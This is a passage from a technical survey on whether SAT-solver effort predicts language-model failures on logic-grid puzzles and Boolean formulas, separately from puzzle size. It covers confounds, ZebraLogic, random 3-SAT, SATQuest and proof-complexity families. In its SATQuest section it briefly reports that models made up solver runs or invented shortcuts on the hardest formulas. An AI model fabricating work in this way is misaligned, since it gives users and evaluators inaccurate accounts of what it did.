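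Failing to find a gain doesn't show that there is none. Shi and Assunção decided in advance to call a gain negligible only if its whole 90% interval lay within 0.02 AUROC of zero. When they added one predictor based on the agent's run to a baseline of task difficulty and model identity, the gain's interval ran from −0.003 to 0.000. A hardness study could use the same method to support the claim that adding solver conflicts to size barely improves predictions of failure.

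### Does size still help once conflicts are known?

The reverse test starts with conflicts and adds size. In the worked example, this cuts the loss from 0.604 to 0.468, so conflicts can't replace size as a difficulty label. If adding conflicts to size lowered the loss but the reverse didn't, a benchmark could reasonably label its puzzles by conflicts alone. If neither addition lowered the loss, the two would carry much the same information.

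Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, ran this kind of test using how far a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves in a puzzle's solution as the measure. This measure alone explained 38.5% of the variance in solve rates, adjusted for the number of predictors. Adding the grid's area and its logarithm raised that to only 41.5%. But nearly every type of puzzle in the benchmark had a median area of 100 cells, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect of size within a type.

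Noise biases the reverse test. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 simulations using the rough ratings, the false link was statistically significant 92% of the time. Larger samples worsen the problem because they make the remaining correlation easier to detect.

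A conflict count from a single solver run measures a puzzle's underlying hardness with error. Size would therefore still seem to improve a prediction of AI failure based on the conflict count, even if underlying hardness explained the whole effect of size. Testing whether the conflict count improves a prediction based on size is safer, because the generator records size exactly and noise in the count mostly makes a real effect look smaller. Averaging log(1 + c), where c is the conflict count, over several solver seeds reduces the error in both tests.

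### What can spoil the comparison

If a model solves every puzzle of a given size or none of them, the results can't show whether hardness predicts failure within that size, because there are no failed and solved puzzles to compare. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 solved all five instances of a puzzle called Tents at each of the three lower levels and none at the highest. Those results show a strong effect of size but not whether hardness matters within a size. *UNVEILING* (2025) found that linguistics puzzles with barely enough evidence for their rules were harder for most models, but found no such correlation for smaller and older models, which did badly in general. A short pilot can find sizes at which the model solves, say, between 20% and 80% of puzzles.

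Puzzles that the solver finishes without conflicts are all tied, so the conflict count can't rank them, although the number of propagations might. One option is to follow Williams and analyse separately whether the solver did any measurable work and, where it did, how much.

With SAT formulas, a conflict count of zero also shows that the formula is satisfiable. A solver often finds a satisfying assignment without a conflict, but it needs at least one to prove a formula UNSAT. A model that answers "SAT" every time is therefore right on every satisfiable formula and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy falls as conflicts rise even though it does no reasoning. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the link between conflicts and accuracy on UNSAT formulas only. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to plots of accuracy against clause density, because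 the share of satisfiable formulas changes with density.

The model's results also add noise, because it may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving half of the puzzles at some size and a 30% chance of solving the rest. A measure that sorted the two halves perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the results of single runs, but about 0.81 with each puzzle's average result over ten runs. Repeated runs help estimate how much of the failure is random, but they don't increase the number of puzzles tested, and an experimenter with a fixed budget will usually learn more about the measure from new puzzles.

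Some replies contain no usable answer. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed to give an answer in the required format on 3.3% to 8.1% of maths problems at the four easier levels and on 18.1% at the hardest. If these replies count as wrong, part of the fall in accuracy comes from formatting failures. If the experimenter drops them, the remaining hard problems may be easier than average, because they are the ones the model finished. Time and token limits cause the same problem. Waugh found that 35% of requests to GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting failed before returning anything, apparently because of a server time limit. It is safest to report how often this happens at each level of conflicts and to run the analysis twice, once counting these replies as wrong and once dropping them.

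Puzzles with the same grid size may differ in prompt length, for instance because one needs more clues. If the longer prompts also have more conflicts, failures caused by long text will seem to be caused by hard search. Adding prompt token count to both regressions mostly corrects for this. Verma found that a correlation between conflicts and one model's output length disappeared after controlling for formula length.

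Sometimes size and conflicts are so closely tied that no analysis can separate them. A partial correlation measures the link between conflicts c and success y after removing the effect of size s:

(r_cy − r_cs · r_sy) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_sy²))

Each r is an ordinary correlation between two of the three variables. If conflicts rank the puzzles in exactly the same order as size, the rank correlation r_cs is 1 and r_cy equals r_sy, so the formula gives 0/0. Software may still print a number because of rounding error, but Verma rightly reports such cases as undefined instead of zero. A near-perfect correlation is nearly as bad, because in a linear regression a correlation of 0.95 between size and conflicts makes the variance of the conflict coefficient about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

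To separate hardness from size, an experimenter can generate many more puzzles than needed at each size and keep a set whose conflict counts vary, as He and colleagues did with Nonograms. Some generators can also raise difficulty without increasing size. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types in *NOLLI* (2026), an English–Korean benchmark, the most obvious measure of size doesn't grow from the easy tier to the hard one.

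### Families, instances and causes

A claim that solver effort predicts AI failure can mean that AI fails more often on puzzle families that take more solver effort, that it fails more often on the instances within a family that take more effort, or that whatever solver effort measures causes the failures. These three claims need separate evidence.

To show that the measure orders families, an experimenter compares the average conflicts and average accuracy of many families. The sample size is the number of families, so two families with a thousand puzzles each give only one comparison, and any other difference between them could explain the result. A correlation across families also may not hold among the puzzles within a family. Assuming that it does is a mistake statisticians have long called the *ecological fallacy*, as Ogunade (2026) points out in *Structure, Association, and Decision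 Value*. In his data on 15 African languages, pooling made one correlation look nearly five times as strong as it was within the languages.

The ranking test and the regression support the claim about instances if the puzzles come from one family and share their settings. This is enough for labelling puzzles or choosing a balanced sample. The tests don't show that the model fails because the puzzle requires search, since conflicts may correlate with an unmeasured feature of the text.

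Testing whether something causes failures requires changing it and seeing whether accuracy changes. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found that models' written reasoning was more often wrong when more of its steps belonged to abandoned attempts. They then removed those attempts from the reasoning, and accuracy rose. To test hardness in puzzles, the experimenter has to change only the hardness, which is difficult because hardness comes from the puzzle's structure. Verma compared formulas of similar size whose shortest proofs differ greatly in length, but the structural change that lengthens the proof also changes the text. Verma also renamed variables and reordered clauses, which doesn't change the length of the shortest proof. One model's accuracy fell sharply, so its failures depended on something other than proof length.

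Sudoku may allow a cleaner experiment. An experimenter could take a puzzle that forces the solver to guess and make two versions, each with a different correct digit added. The digits would be chosen so that the solver can finish the first version without guessing but still has to guess in the second. The two versions would have the same solution, the same number of givens and almost identical prompts. If models solved the first version more often across many pairs, neither size nor prompt length could explain the difference. The added digit might still help a model in a way the solver's count doesn't capture, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with several digits for each puzzle.

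## Logic-grid puzzles and random formulas, where size and solver effort rise together

ZebraLogic labels the difficulty of its logic-grid puzzles in two ways, by grid size and by a solver's conflict count. Random Boolean formulas have a third measure, clause density, which strongly affects how long a solver has to search. Researchers have plotted language models' accuracy against all three measures, and accuracy tends to fall as the search gets longer. But most of these plots pool puzzles of different sizes, so size alone could explain the fall.

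### ZebraLogic's two measures

Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. A grid has N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and pet, where N and M each range from 2 to 6. Each attribute has one value for each house, so there are N! = N × (N−1) × … × 1 ways to assign its values, and (N!)^M ways to fill the whole grid. This number, which they call the search space, ranges from 4 for the smallest grids to about 1.4 × 10^17 for the largest.

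Adding a house enlarges the search space more than adding an attribute does. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 12 cells and 1,296 possible grids, while one with four houses and three attributes has the same number of cells but 13,824 possible grids. Lin and colleagues present the search space as a measure of an instance's complexity, but it depends only on the numbers of houses and attributes, which are generator settings, so it is the same for all 40 puzzles of one size.

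Their second measure does differ from puzzle to puzzle. They ran Z3, a widely used solver that learns clauses from conflicts, 32 times on each puzzle and took the average number of conflicts.

### Accuracy by grid size

Lin and colleagues sorted the 25 puzzle sizes into four groups by search space. The table shows the share of puzzles in which a model filled in every cell correctly. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the other models. All scores date from early 2025 or earlier.

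| Group | Possible grids | Puzzles | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10^3 | 320 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 280 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% |
| Large | 10^6 to 10^10 | 200 | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% |
| X-Large | over 10^10 | 200 | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% |
| All | | 1,000 | 81.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% |

The comparison between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is not quite fair, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result, but the drop from small to large grids is far too big for that to matter.

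Lin and colleagues report that most models struggle once a puzzle has more than about 10^7 possible grids, roughly the number for four houses and five attributes, or once Z3 runs into more than 20 conflicts. Both thresholds may describe the same puzzles. If most puzzles with more than 20 conflicts also have large grids, accuracy will drop at both thresholds whichever quantity is responsible.

The thresholds also depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most Medium puzzles, while o1 solved 78% of the Large ones. Among the Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy from 39.4% to 81.3% on Small puzzles and from 0.7% to 22.5% on Medium ones, but only from 0% to 1.5% on Large ones. Later models have probably moved the thresholds further. A later benchmark paper quotes a score of 88% on the Large group for OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025.

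### Hidden tokens and conflicts

A model's effort may also track a solver's effort, even when the model answers correctly. Before it answers, o1-preview, an early version of o1, writes reasoning that users cannot see, but they can see how many tokens (word fragments) it used. Lin and colleagues plotted this token count against Z3 conflicts for each puzzle. Below 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30, the count levelled off, which they suggest may mean the model had reached the limit of its reasoning capacity.

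At 400 tokens per conflict, a puzzle with 20 conflicts would take about 8,000 tokens. The average over all puzzles was 5,346 tokens, roughly ten times GPT-4o's visible output. The ratio of tokens to conflicts can't hold for puzzles with very few conflicts, because even a puzzle with none takes some tokens to read and answer.

Hidden tokens rose with the search space as well as with Z3's effort, and a larger grid takes more writing however the model solves it. The correlation with Z3's effort therefore doesn't establish that the model searches in much the same way as Z3. In Verma's work on formulas, a similar correlation disappeared after controlling for formula length, which is a reason to expect that size explains at least part of this one.

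o1's visible reasoning gives little support to the comparison with a solver. Lin and colleagues found that on larger puzzles it was often incomplete even when the answer was right. In one example, o1 rules out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob, then puts him in house 3 without explaining why it excluded house 2. The hidden reasoning may be more careful, but they could see only a summary of it, which mentioned revisiting clues and reconsidering assumptions without explaining individual decisions.

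### Forty puzzles of each size

Lin and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, whether a model fails more often on the high-conflict puzzles of a given size. They plot accuracy against conflicts with all sizes together, plot accuracy against search space, and chart the average number of conflicts at each grid size.

The design would allow that test because each size has 40 puzzles, each with a conflict count. If DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was the same at every size within a group, each of the ten Large and X-Large sizes would give more than 300 pairs of one failed and one solved puzzle, or about 3,200 pairs in all. If the failed puzzle had more conflicts in 59% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could easily miss a weaker effect. The test should also control for prompt length.

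Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be much less useful for this, because it solved only about 8 of the 200 Large puzzles. Repeated attempts can help with such models. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of the Large puzzles on a single attempt, but when Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers for each puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of the puzzles. An experimenter could use those answers to estimate how often GPT-4o solves each puzzle, and check whether that rate falls as conflicts rise among puzzles of the same size. On X-Large puzzles, 128 attempts produced a correct answer for only 7%, so most would still have an estimated solve rate of zero.

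### The same grid from another generator

Grid size is a weaker guide to difficulty than the ZebraLogic table suggests. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) generates the same kind of puzzle in nine languages, with more types of clue. It also adds *red herrings*, statements that don't help to solve the puzzle, such as that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs.

The model o3-mini solved 42% of puzzles with four houses, five attributes and five red herrings. It solved 88% of ZebraLogic's Large group, which includes that grid size, and Bruun and Smart say that red herrings fully explain the gap. Their results don't support this, because removing the red herrings raised accuracy by 15 points, with a standard error of 7, which leaves about 31 of the 46 points unexplained. Part of the remainder may come from comparing one size with an average over five sizes. The clue types,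 the instructions and the example in ZebraLogic's prompt may also matter.

Two generators can produce puzzles with the same grid size and very different failure rates. Solver measurements might have predicted the difference, but Bruun and Smart recorded only size. Running Z3 on both sets would show whether the set o3-mini failed on more often also causes more solver conflicts.

Red herrings made o3-mini fail more often, which solver counts would not predict, because red herrings rule out no solutions and so give a solver nothing extra to search. The effect occurred mostly in larger puzzles. Averaged over all the sizes tested, five red herrings lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, and one lowered it by 0.9.

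Bruun and Smart also compared puzzles of the same size, but by clue type rather than solver effort. For each grid size, they fitted a regression to predict the share of correct cells from how often each type of clue appeared. They found no clear pattern across sizes. With 14 clue types and 100 puzzles per size, the regressions could have detected only large effects, so clue types may still matter.

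### When a solver does the deduction

On GridPuzzles, another set of logic-grid puzzles, grid size predicted failure better than human difficulty ratings did, but the system tested was unusual. The set contains 274 puzzles in five sizes, which people have rated as easy, medium or hard. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to translate each puzzle into a program in a logic language, and a solver called clingo then ran the program to find the answer.

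This result is roughly what we would expect, because the model only translates the clues and clingo does the deduction. A puzzle that people find tricky needn't be harder for the system if its clues are easy to translate. Schrader and colleagues interpret the result this way and count it as a strength of their method. We can learn little from the result about models that have to do the deduction themselves.

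Part of the size effect also came from the solver, clingo. Some of the largest puzzles went unsolved because they needed too much computation. One likely reason is that clingo first checks that the program allows every possible grid before any clues are added, and the number of possible grids rises from 576 for the smallest puzzles to about 373 million for the largest. A failure on a large puzzle in this system may therefore be due to clingo rather than the language model.

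### The phase transition in random formulas

In random *3-SAT*, every clause has three literals, and a program picks the variables and negations at random. For formulas with many variables, the chance that a formula is satisfiable drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as clause density passes about 4.27. Researchers call this drop a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature.

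A short calculation shows why more clauses leave fewer solutions. A clause with three different variables fails only when all three of its literals are false, so it rules out one eighth of all assignments. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and with m random clauses the average number that satisfy everything is

2^n × (7/8)^m.

For 10 variables, that is about 269 solutions with 10 clauses, 3.3 with 43 clauses and 0.02 with 80.

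The average number of solutions can't be used to locate the transition exactly, because it falls below one only at a density of about 5.19, well after most large formulas have become UNSAT. At the threshold, formulas with 100 variables have more than 200,000 solutions on average, yet about half have none. A few formulas with huge numbers of solutions pull the average up.

Solver effort peaks near the same density, so formulas go from easy to hard and back to easy as density rises. With few clauses, many different guesses lead to a solution. With many clauses, each guess forces so many other values that a bad one soon produces a contradiction, and the solver can abandon that branch early. Near the threshold, there are few solutions or none, but there are also too few clauses for bad guesses to produce contradictions quickly, so the solver goes deep into many branches before abandoning them.

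This helps separate hardness from size. If the number of variables stays fixed, raising the density always adds clauses and lengthens the prompt, but beyond the threshold it also reduces the search required. Past that point, a model that fails because prompts are long should keep getting worse, while a model that fails because the search is long should recover.

### Language models near the threshold

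Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) found in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that models do recover. They generated about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. In the main version, each formula became a menu problem, where every variable is a dish and every clause is a diner with likes and dislikes. The model had to choose which dishes to order so that every diner had at least one wish met, or report that this was impossible.

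Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before. Accuracy was high at low and high densities and fell to around 10% in the hard region between them. DeepSeek-R1 also dipped, but it did better in the hard region than the other models in the easy ones. They conclude that a problem's inherent hardness explains the failures better than its size does.

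Accuracy recovered on the longest prompts, which is good evidence that prompt length isn't the only cause of the dip. But the dip doesn't show that search is the cause, because a model could produce the same easy-hard-easy curve without searching. Suppose a model outputs a plausible-looking order when the list of diners is short and "impossible" when the list is long. At low densities, many orders work, so its guess has a fair chance of being right. Near the threshold, its guessed orders mostly fail, because about half the formulas have no solution and the rest have few. At high densities, almost every formula is UNSAT, so "impossible" is nearly always right.

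Hazra and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiability. The very low accuracy in the hard region also fits this explanation. A model that always answered "impossible" would score about 50% at the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. Models scored far below that, so they must have proposed many orders that didn't work.

Their results on *2-SAT*, where every clause has only two literals, add to the doubt. Fast methods can solve these formulas without the long search that 3-SAT may require. But the chance that a formula is satisfiable still drops sharply at a density of 1, and accuracy dipped there for every model except DeepSeek-R1, which was near-perfect on 2-SAT. Hazra and colleagues take the dip as sensitivity to structure even in easier problems. It also suggests that accuracy can dip at the threshold when there is little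 search to do.

Besides density, Hazra and colleagues measured the share of the 2^n possible assignments that satisfy each formula, using only satisfiable 3-SAT formulas. Most models did better when this share was higher, both inside and outside the hard region, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed. This is a better test than the density curve because leaving out the UNSAT formulas removes the advantage of answering "impossible". But the analysis doesn't separate the effect of this share from that of prompt length. Across random formulas with m clauses, the average share is (7/8)^m, so formulas with a lower share tend to have more clauses and therefore longer prompts.

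In the examples that Hazra and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows some errors related to search and others related to size. The model guessed values, followed their consequences and backtracked after contradictions, much as a solver does, but it sometimes stopped before exploring every branch and declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A harder search would make that mistake more likely. In other cases it treated a variable as still set after undoing the guess that had set it, or overlooked a clause, considering only 47 of 48. A longer list of clauses would make overlooking one more likely, even if the formula needed no search.

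The small formulas limit what the study can show about search. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so easy and hard formulas differ little in difficulty compared with formulas whose SAT solver running times differ by factors of thousands. The phase transition is also gradual at this size and becomes sharp only as the number of variables grows.

### Accuracy against solver decisions

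*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy directly against solver effort. Its test set has 140 pairs of formulas, ten for each number of variables from 3 to 16. Each pair has a satisfiable formula and a nearly identical unsatisfiable one, so it is hard to guess the answer from how a formula looks. Density is always 4, but clauses vary in length, so the 3-SAT threshold doesn't apply directly.

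Zhao and colleagues set five tasks:

- deciding whether a formula is satisfiable
- finding an assignment that satisfies it
- satisfying as many clauses as possible
- finding a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes an UNSAT formula satisfiable
- finding a minimal set of clauses that already contradict each other

Zhao and colleagues measured each formula's difficulty by the number of decisions a solver made on it. As decisions rose from about 4 to more than 1,000, accuracy tended to fall, and models generally wrote longer answers. On the last two tasks, however, o3-mini's answers became shorter on the hardest formulas. They report that models often made up solver runs or invented shortcuts at this point. A study that measured effort by answer length would rate these formulas as easier than they are.

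The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Across all tasks and formats, o3-mini had the highest accuracy, at 56%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 42%.

Fixing the density removes it as a confound but strengthens the confound with size, because every extra variable brings four extra clauses. A formula with 3 variables has 12 clauses, and one with 16 has 64. Larger formulas also give a solver more to decide. Because the plots pool all the sizes, the fall in accuracy as solver decisions increase could be an effect of size.

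Zhao and colleagues note that models do worst on the tasks where solvers make the most decisions, such as finding a minimal contradictory set, but differences in the solvers or in answer length could also produce this pattern. They used a different solver for most of the tasks. A program that finds a minimal contradictory set may solve many smaller formulas along the way, so its decision count isn't comparable to that of a program that solves one formula once. The model also has to return a longer answer for this task, with one digit per clause instead of a single digit for the whole formula.

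Zhao and colleagues also gave models the same formulas in different formats. DeepSeek-R1 found a satisfying assignment for 76% of the formulas when they were written in mathematical notation, 67% in the compact number format that solvers read, and 57% as a story about cookies. The solver's decision count is the same for all three formats because the formulas don't change. The count can help rank formulas within one format, but predicting a model's accuracy also requires knowing how the formulas are presented.

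As with ZebraLogic, the data would support a better comparison than the one in the paper. The preprint by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) states that the released dataset includes solver statistics for every formula. Anyone with the models' answers could therefore compare formulas with the same number of variables and check whether the models failed more often on those that required more solver decisions. Ten formulas per size is a small sample, and the smallest formulas may all need similar numbers of decisions. But the generator is public, so it would be easy to produce more formulas at a few well-chosen sizes.

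### Clause counts in SATBench

Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy only against the number of clauses, not against any measure of solver effort. As described earlier, accuracy on their 2,100 puzzles fell as the number of clauses rose. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, correctly labelling 89.4% of formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but only 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. These scores are also from 2025.

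The clause counts probably don't measure search at all. The formulas average 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. A random 3-SAT formula with that ratio would almost certainly be satisfiable and very easy to solve. Many of these formulas are still unsatisfiable, because short clauses can contradict each other even when there are few, as in the four-clause example about musicians.

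A typical unsatisfiable formula in SATBench must also contain a lot of irrelevant text. A minimal contradictory set of clauses, meaning one that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed, always has more clauses than variables. In a formula with 21 clauses and 36 variables, such a set can involve at most 20 variables, so at least 16 are irrelevant to the contradiction. Adding clauses may make the contradiction more complicated, or it may only add irrelevant text around a simple one, much like Bruun and Smart's red herrings. Running a solver on each formula could help tell these cases apart.

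Models did better on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. Wei and colleagues explain this by the need to rule out every possible assignment before calling a formula unsatisfiable. That may explain part of the gap, but a model that leans towards answering "satisfiable" would show the same gap. They also had GPT-4o check the reasoning behind each correct label, and the reasoning was much less reliable for satisfiable formulas than for unsatisfiable ones. Justifying "satisfiable" requires an assignment that works, and many correct labels came without one, so the models probably guessed some of them.

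*Verdict accuracy*, the share of formulas a model labels correctly whether or not it can show why, is thus a weak outcome for testing a hardness measure. Hazra and colleagues' results also suggest this, since DeepSeek-R1 often recognised that a formula was satisfiable without finding a valid assignment. Counting only valid assignments as correct removes most of the benefit of guessing. Unsatisfiable formulas have no equally short proof to ask for, so lucky guesses are harder to exclude.

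### What the curves can show

| Study | Difficulty measure | What else changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Z3 conflicts | grid size |
| Hazra and colleagues | clause density | number of clauses, share of satisfiable formulas, number of solutions |
| Zhao and colleagues | solver decisions | numbers of variables and clauses |
| Wei and colleagues | number of clauses | prompt length, amount of irrelevant text |

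The plots by Lin and Zhao and their colleagues support the claim that early-2025 models failed more often on families of puzzles that took solvers more work. That is enough to choose an easy set and a hard set. It doesn't show that solver effort predicts failure better than size does, because size would have given a similar ordering without running a solver. Hazra and colleagues have stronger evidence against size, since accuracy recovers at high densities even as the number of clauses rises, but the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas could also explain that recovery.

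Random formulas make it easy to remove these confounds. An experimenter could generate thousands of formulas with the same number of variables and clauses, and therefore the same density. Solver effort would still vary, as it did in Kilby and colleagues' sets of random formulas. Keeping only satisfiable formulas and requiring a valid assignment would prevent a model from scoring by answering "impossible". Formulas with fewer solutions may still be both harder to search and harder to guess, so the analysis should include the number of solutions alongside the conflict count.

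The best size for such an experiment depends on the model. Formulas with 100 variables give a much wider spread of solver effort than formulas with 10, but they have about 427 clauses at the threshold, which may be more than the model can handle. As models improve, experimenters can use larger formulas, where differences in search are easier to measure.

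## Formulas of similar size whose shortest proofs differ

When random formulas differ in the amount of search they require, they usually also differ in their number of clauses or their chance of being satisfiable, which makes the effect of search hard to isolate. Logicians have found pairs of formulas that largely avoid this problem. Both formulas in a pair are UNSAT and almost equal in size, but in large pairs the shortest proof of one is vastly longer than that of the other. If search makes language models fail, they should fail more often on the formula with the longer proof.

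### Resolution step by step

The resolution rule merges a clause containing x with one containing "not x" and drops both literals. Any assignment that satisfies both old clauses also satisfies the new one, because the value of x can make only one of the old clauses true. If repeated steps lead to a clause with no literals, no assignment can satisfy the formula. These steps form a *refutation*, and every UNSAT formula has at least one.

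Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, give an example with five clauses, equivalent to these:

1. (x or y)
2. (x or not y or z)
3. (not x or z)
4. (not y or not z)
5. (y or not z)

Their refutation takes five steps. It first combines clauses 4 and 5 into (not z), then combines (not z) with clause 3 to get (not x) and with clause 2 to get (x or not y). Combining (x or not y) with clause 1 gives (x), which contradicts (not x).

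A shorter refutation takes four steps. Clauses 1 and 2 give (x or z), which combines with clause 3 to give (z). Clauses 4 and 5 give (not z), which combines with (z) to give the contradiction. No refutation can be shorter, because any refutation must use all five clauses. Buss and Nordström count the starting clauses as part of a proof's length, so the longer refutation has length ten and the shorter one has length nine.

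Finding the shortest refutation of a larger formula is very hard. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a refutation even roughly as short as the shortest. *How to discover short, shorter, and the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) compares the shortest refutations of small random formulas with those produced by CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. On formulas with 30 or more clauses, CaDiCaL's refutations were typically at least 50% longer than the shortest, and many were at least twice as long. An earlier exact method could handle only formulas with up to about a dozen clauses.

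In practice, an experimenter can therefore either use solver conflicts as a rough substitute for proof length or choose families of formulas whose proof lengths mathematicians have already worked out. Either way, the formulas must be UNSAT. Buss and Nordström point out that a solver could in principle go straight to a satisfying assignment, so it is hard to prove that any satisfiable formula requires a long search.

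### Wide clauses and long proofs

The *width* of a clause is its number of literals, and the width of a refutation is the width of its widest clause. A narrow refutation can't be very long, because there are few narrow clauses to derive. With 60 variables, for example, only about 281,000 clauses have three or fewer literals, and a refutation never needs to derive the same clause twice.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved a kind of converse in 2001, that a formula with a short refutation must also have a fairly narrow one. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), this result unified and simplified nearly all the earlier proofs that certain formulas need long refutations. To show that every refutation is long, it is enough to show that every refutation contains a wide clause, which is often easier. Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024), in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of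 Parity for Resolution and CDCL*, state the bound in a form equivalent to

length ≥ exp(c · (w − w₀)² / n).

Here n is the number of variables, w₀ is the width of the formula's widest clause, w is the width that every refutation must reach, and c is a constant. If w grows in proportion to n while w₀ stays fixed, the length grows exponentially. If w grows only as fast as the square root of n, the bound is too weak to be useful.

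These bounds also apply to CDCL solvers, because a CDCL run on an UNSAT formula yields a resolution refutation. Even with lucky or well-chosen guesses, the run can't be shorter than the shortest refutation.

### Pigeonhole formulas

A *pigeonhole formula* states that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. It has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One clause per pigeon lists the holes it could go in, and the other clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Three holes give 12 variables and 22 clauses, and seven holes give 56 variables and 204 clauses.

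People can tell that the pigeonhole formula is UNSAT by counting the pigeons and the holes. Resolution cannot count this way, because each clause mentions particular pigeons in particular holes. Haken proved in 1985 that the refutations must be exponentially long. As *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) states the result, for some constant c greater than 1 there is no refutation of size c^n. The number of variables grows roughly as n², so a formula with 56 variables has only seven holes.

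### Parity on ladders and expanders

A *Tseitin formula* is built from a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each edge is a true-or-false variable, and each vertex is assigned either "odd" or "even", which the number of true edges at that vertex must match. If the graph is a triangle and every vertex is assigned "odd", exactly one of the two edges at each vertex must be true. Any two sides must then have different values, which is impossible with three sides and only two values.

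In any graph, adding up the true edges at every vertex counts each edge twice, so the total is always even. If the requirements add up to an odd number, as in the triangle, no assignment can meet them. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) explains that on a connected graph, the formula is UNSAT only if the requirements add up to an odd number. A vertex with three edges needs four clauses of three literals to express its requirement, and a vertex with two edges needs two clauses of two literals.

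On a *ladder* graph, which has two rails joined by rungs, a refutation can start at one end and add up the requirements rung by rung. Edges inside the finished part are counted twice and cancel out, so the running total depends only on the two rail edges leading to the next rung. Two short clauses can state whether exactly one of those edges is true. Each rung takes about the same number of steps, so the length of the refutation grows in proportion to the number of rungs.

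An *expander* is a graph in which each vertex has only a few edges, but separating any large group of vertices from the rest means cutting many edges. Adding up the requirements of a large group therefore leaves a parity statement about many edges at once. A parity statement about k edges takes 2^(k−1) clauses of k literals each: 2 clauses for two edges, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty. This explains only why the strategy of adding up requirements produces long proofs, but Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution refutation is exponentially long for suitable expanders.

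The two graphs differ in *treewidth*, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Ladders have a treewidth of 2 however long they are, while the treewidth of expanders grows in proportion to the number of vertices. De Colnet and Mengel proved that, when the number of edges per vertex is limited, treewidth completely determines which families have short refutations that never resolve on the same variable twice along any path. Chew and colleagues note that, for resolution in general, the cases between logarithmic and linear treewidth are still open.

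The long proofs are a weakness of resolution that other methods don't share. Each requirement fixes whether a sum is odd or even, so the requirements can be added together like ordinary equations. Anyone who recognises a Tseitin formula on a connected graph can add up the requirements and check whether the total is odd, which is as easy on an expander as on a ladder of the same size. Proof length should therefore predict a model's failures only if the model searches roughly like a SAT solver.

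### Equal clause counts

In the workshop paper *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) tested language models on Tseitin formulas with matched numbers of clauses, with random formulas and chains of implications as controls. They found that Tseitin families built on different graph structures could still differ substantially in difficulty. They conclude that clause and variable counts are not enough to understand how models judge satisfiability, and propose using proof length to diagnose failures on UNSAT formulas.

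Matching the number of clauses still leaves other aspects of size free to vary. Three Tseitin formulas with 64 clauses each show how much:

| Edges per vertex | Vertices | Variables | Clauses | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The last formula has twice as many literals as the first and half as many variables. According to Verma, Jiang and Cai's families differed in number of variables, input length and clause width, so any of these could account for part of the differences they found. Jiang and Cai describe their study as preliminary and leave the comparison of individual formulas by solver effort to future work.

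They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one of the two answers, which is important for interpreting Verma's results.

### Verma's near-matched pair

Verma's single-author preprint from July 2026 compares Tseitin formulas on ladders with those on random graphs that have three edges at every vertex. Large random graphs of this kind are very likely to be expanders, though Verma didn't check each one. The two families of formulas have almost the same density, and no clause in either has more than three literals.

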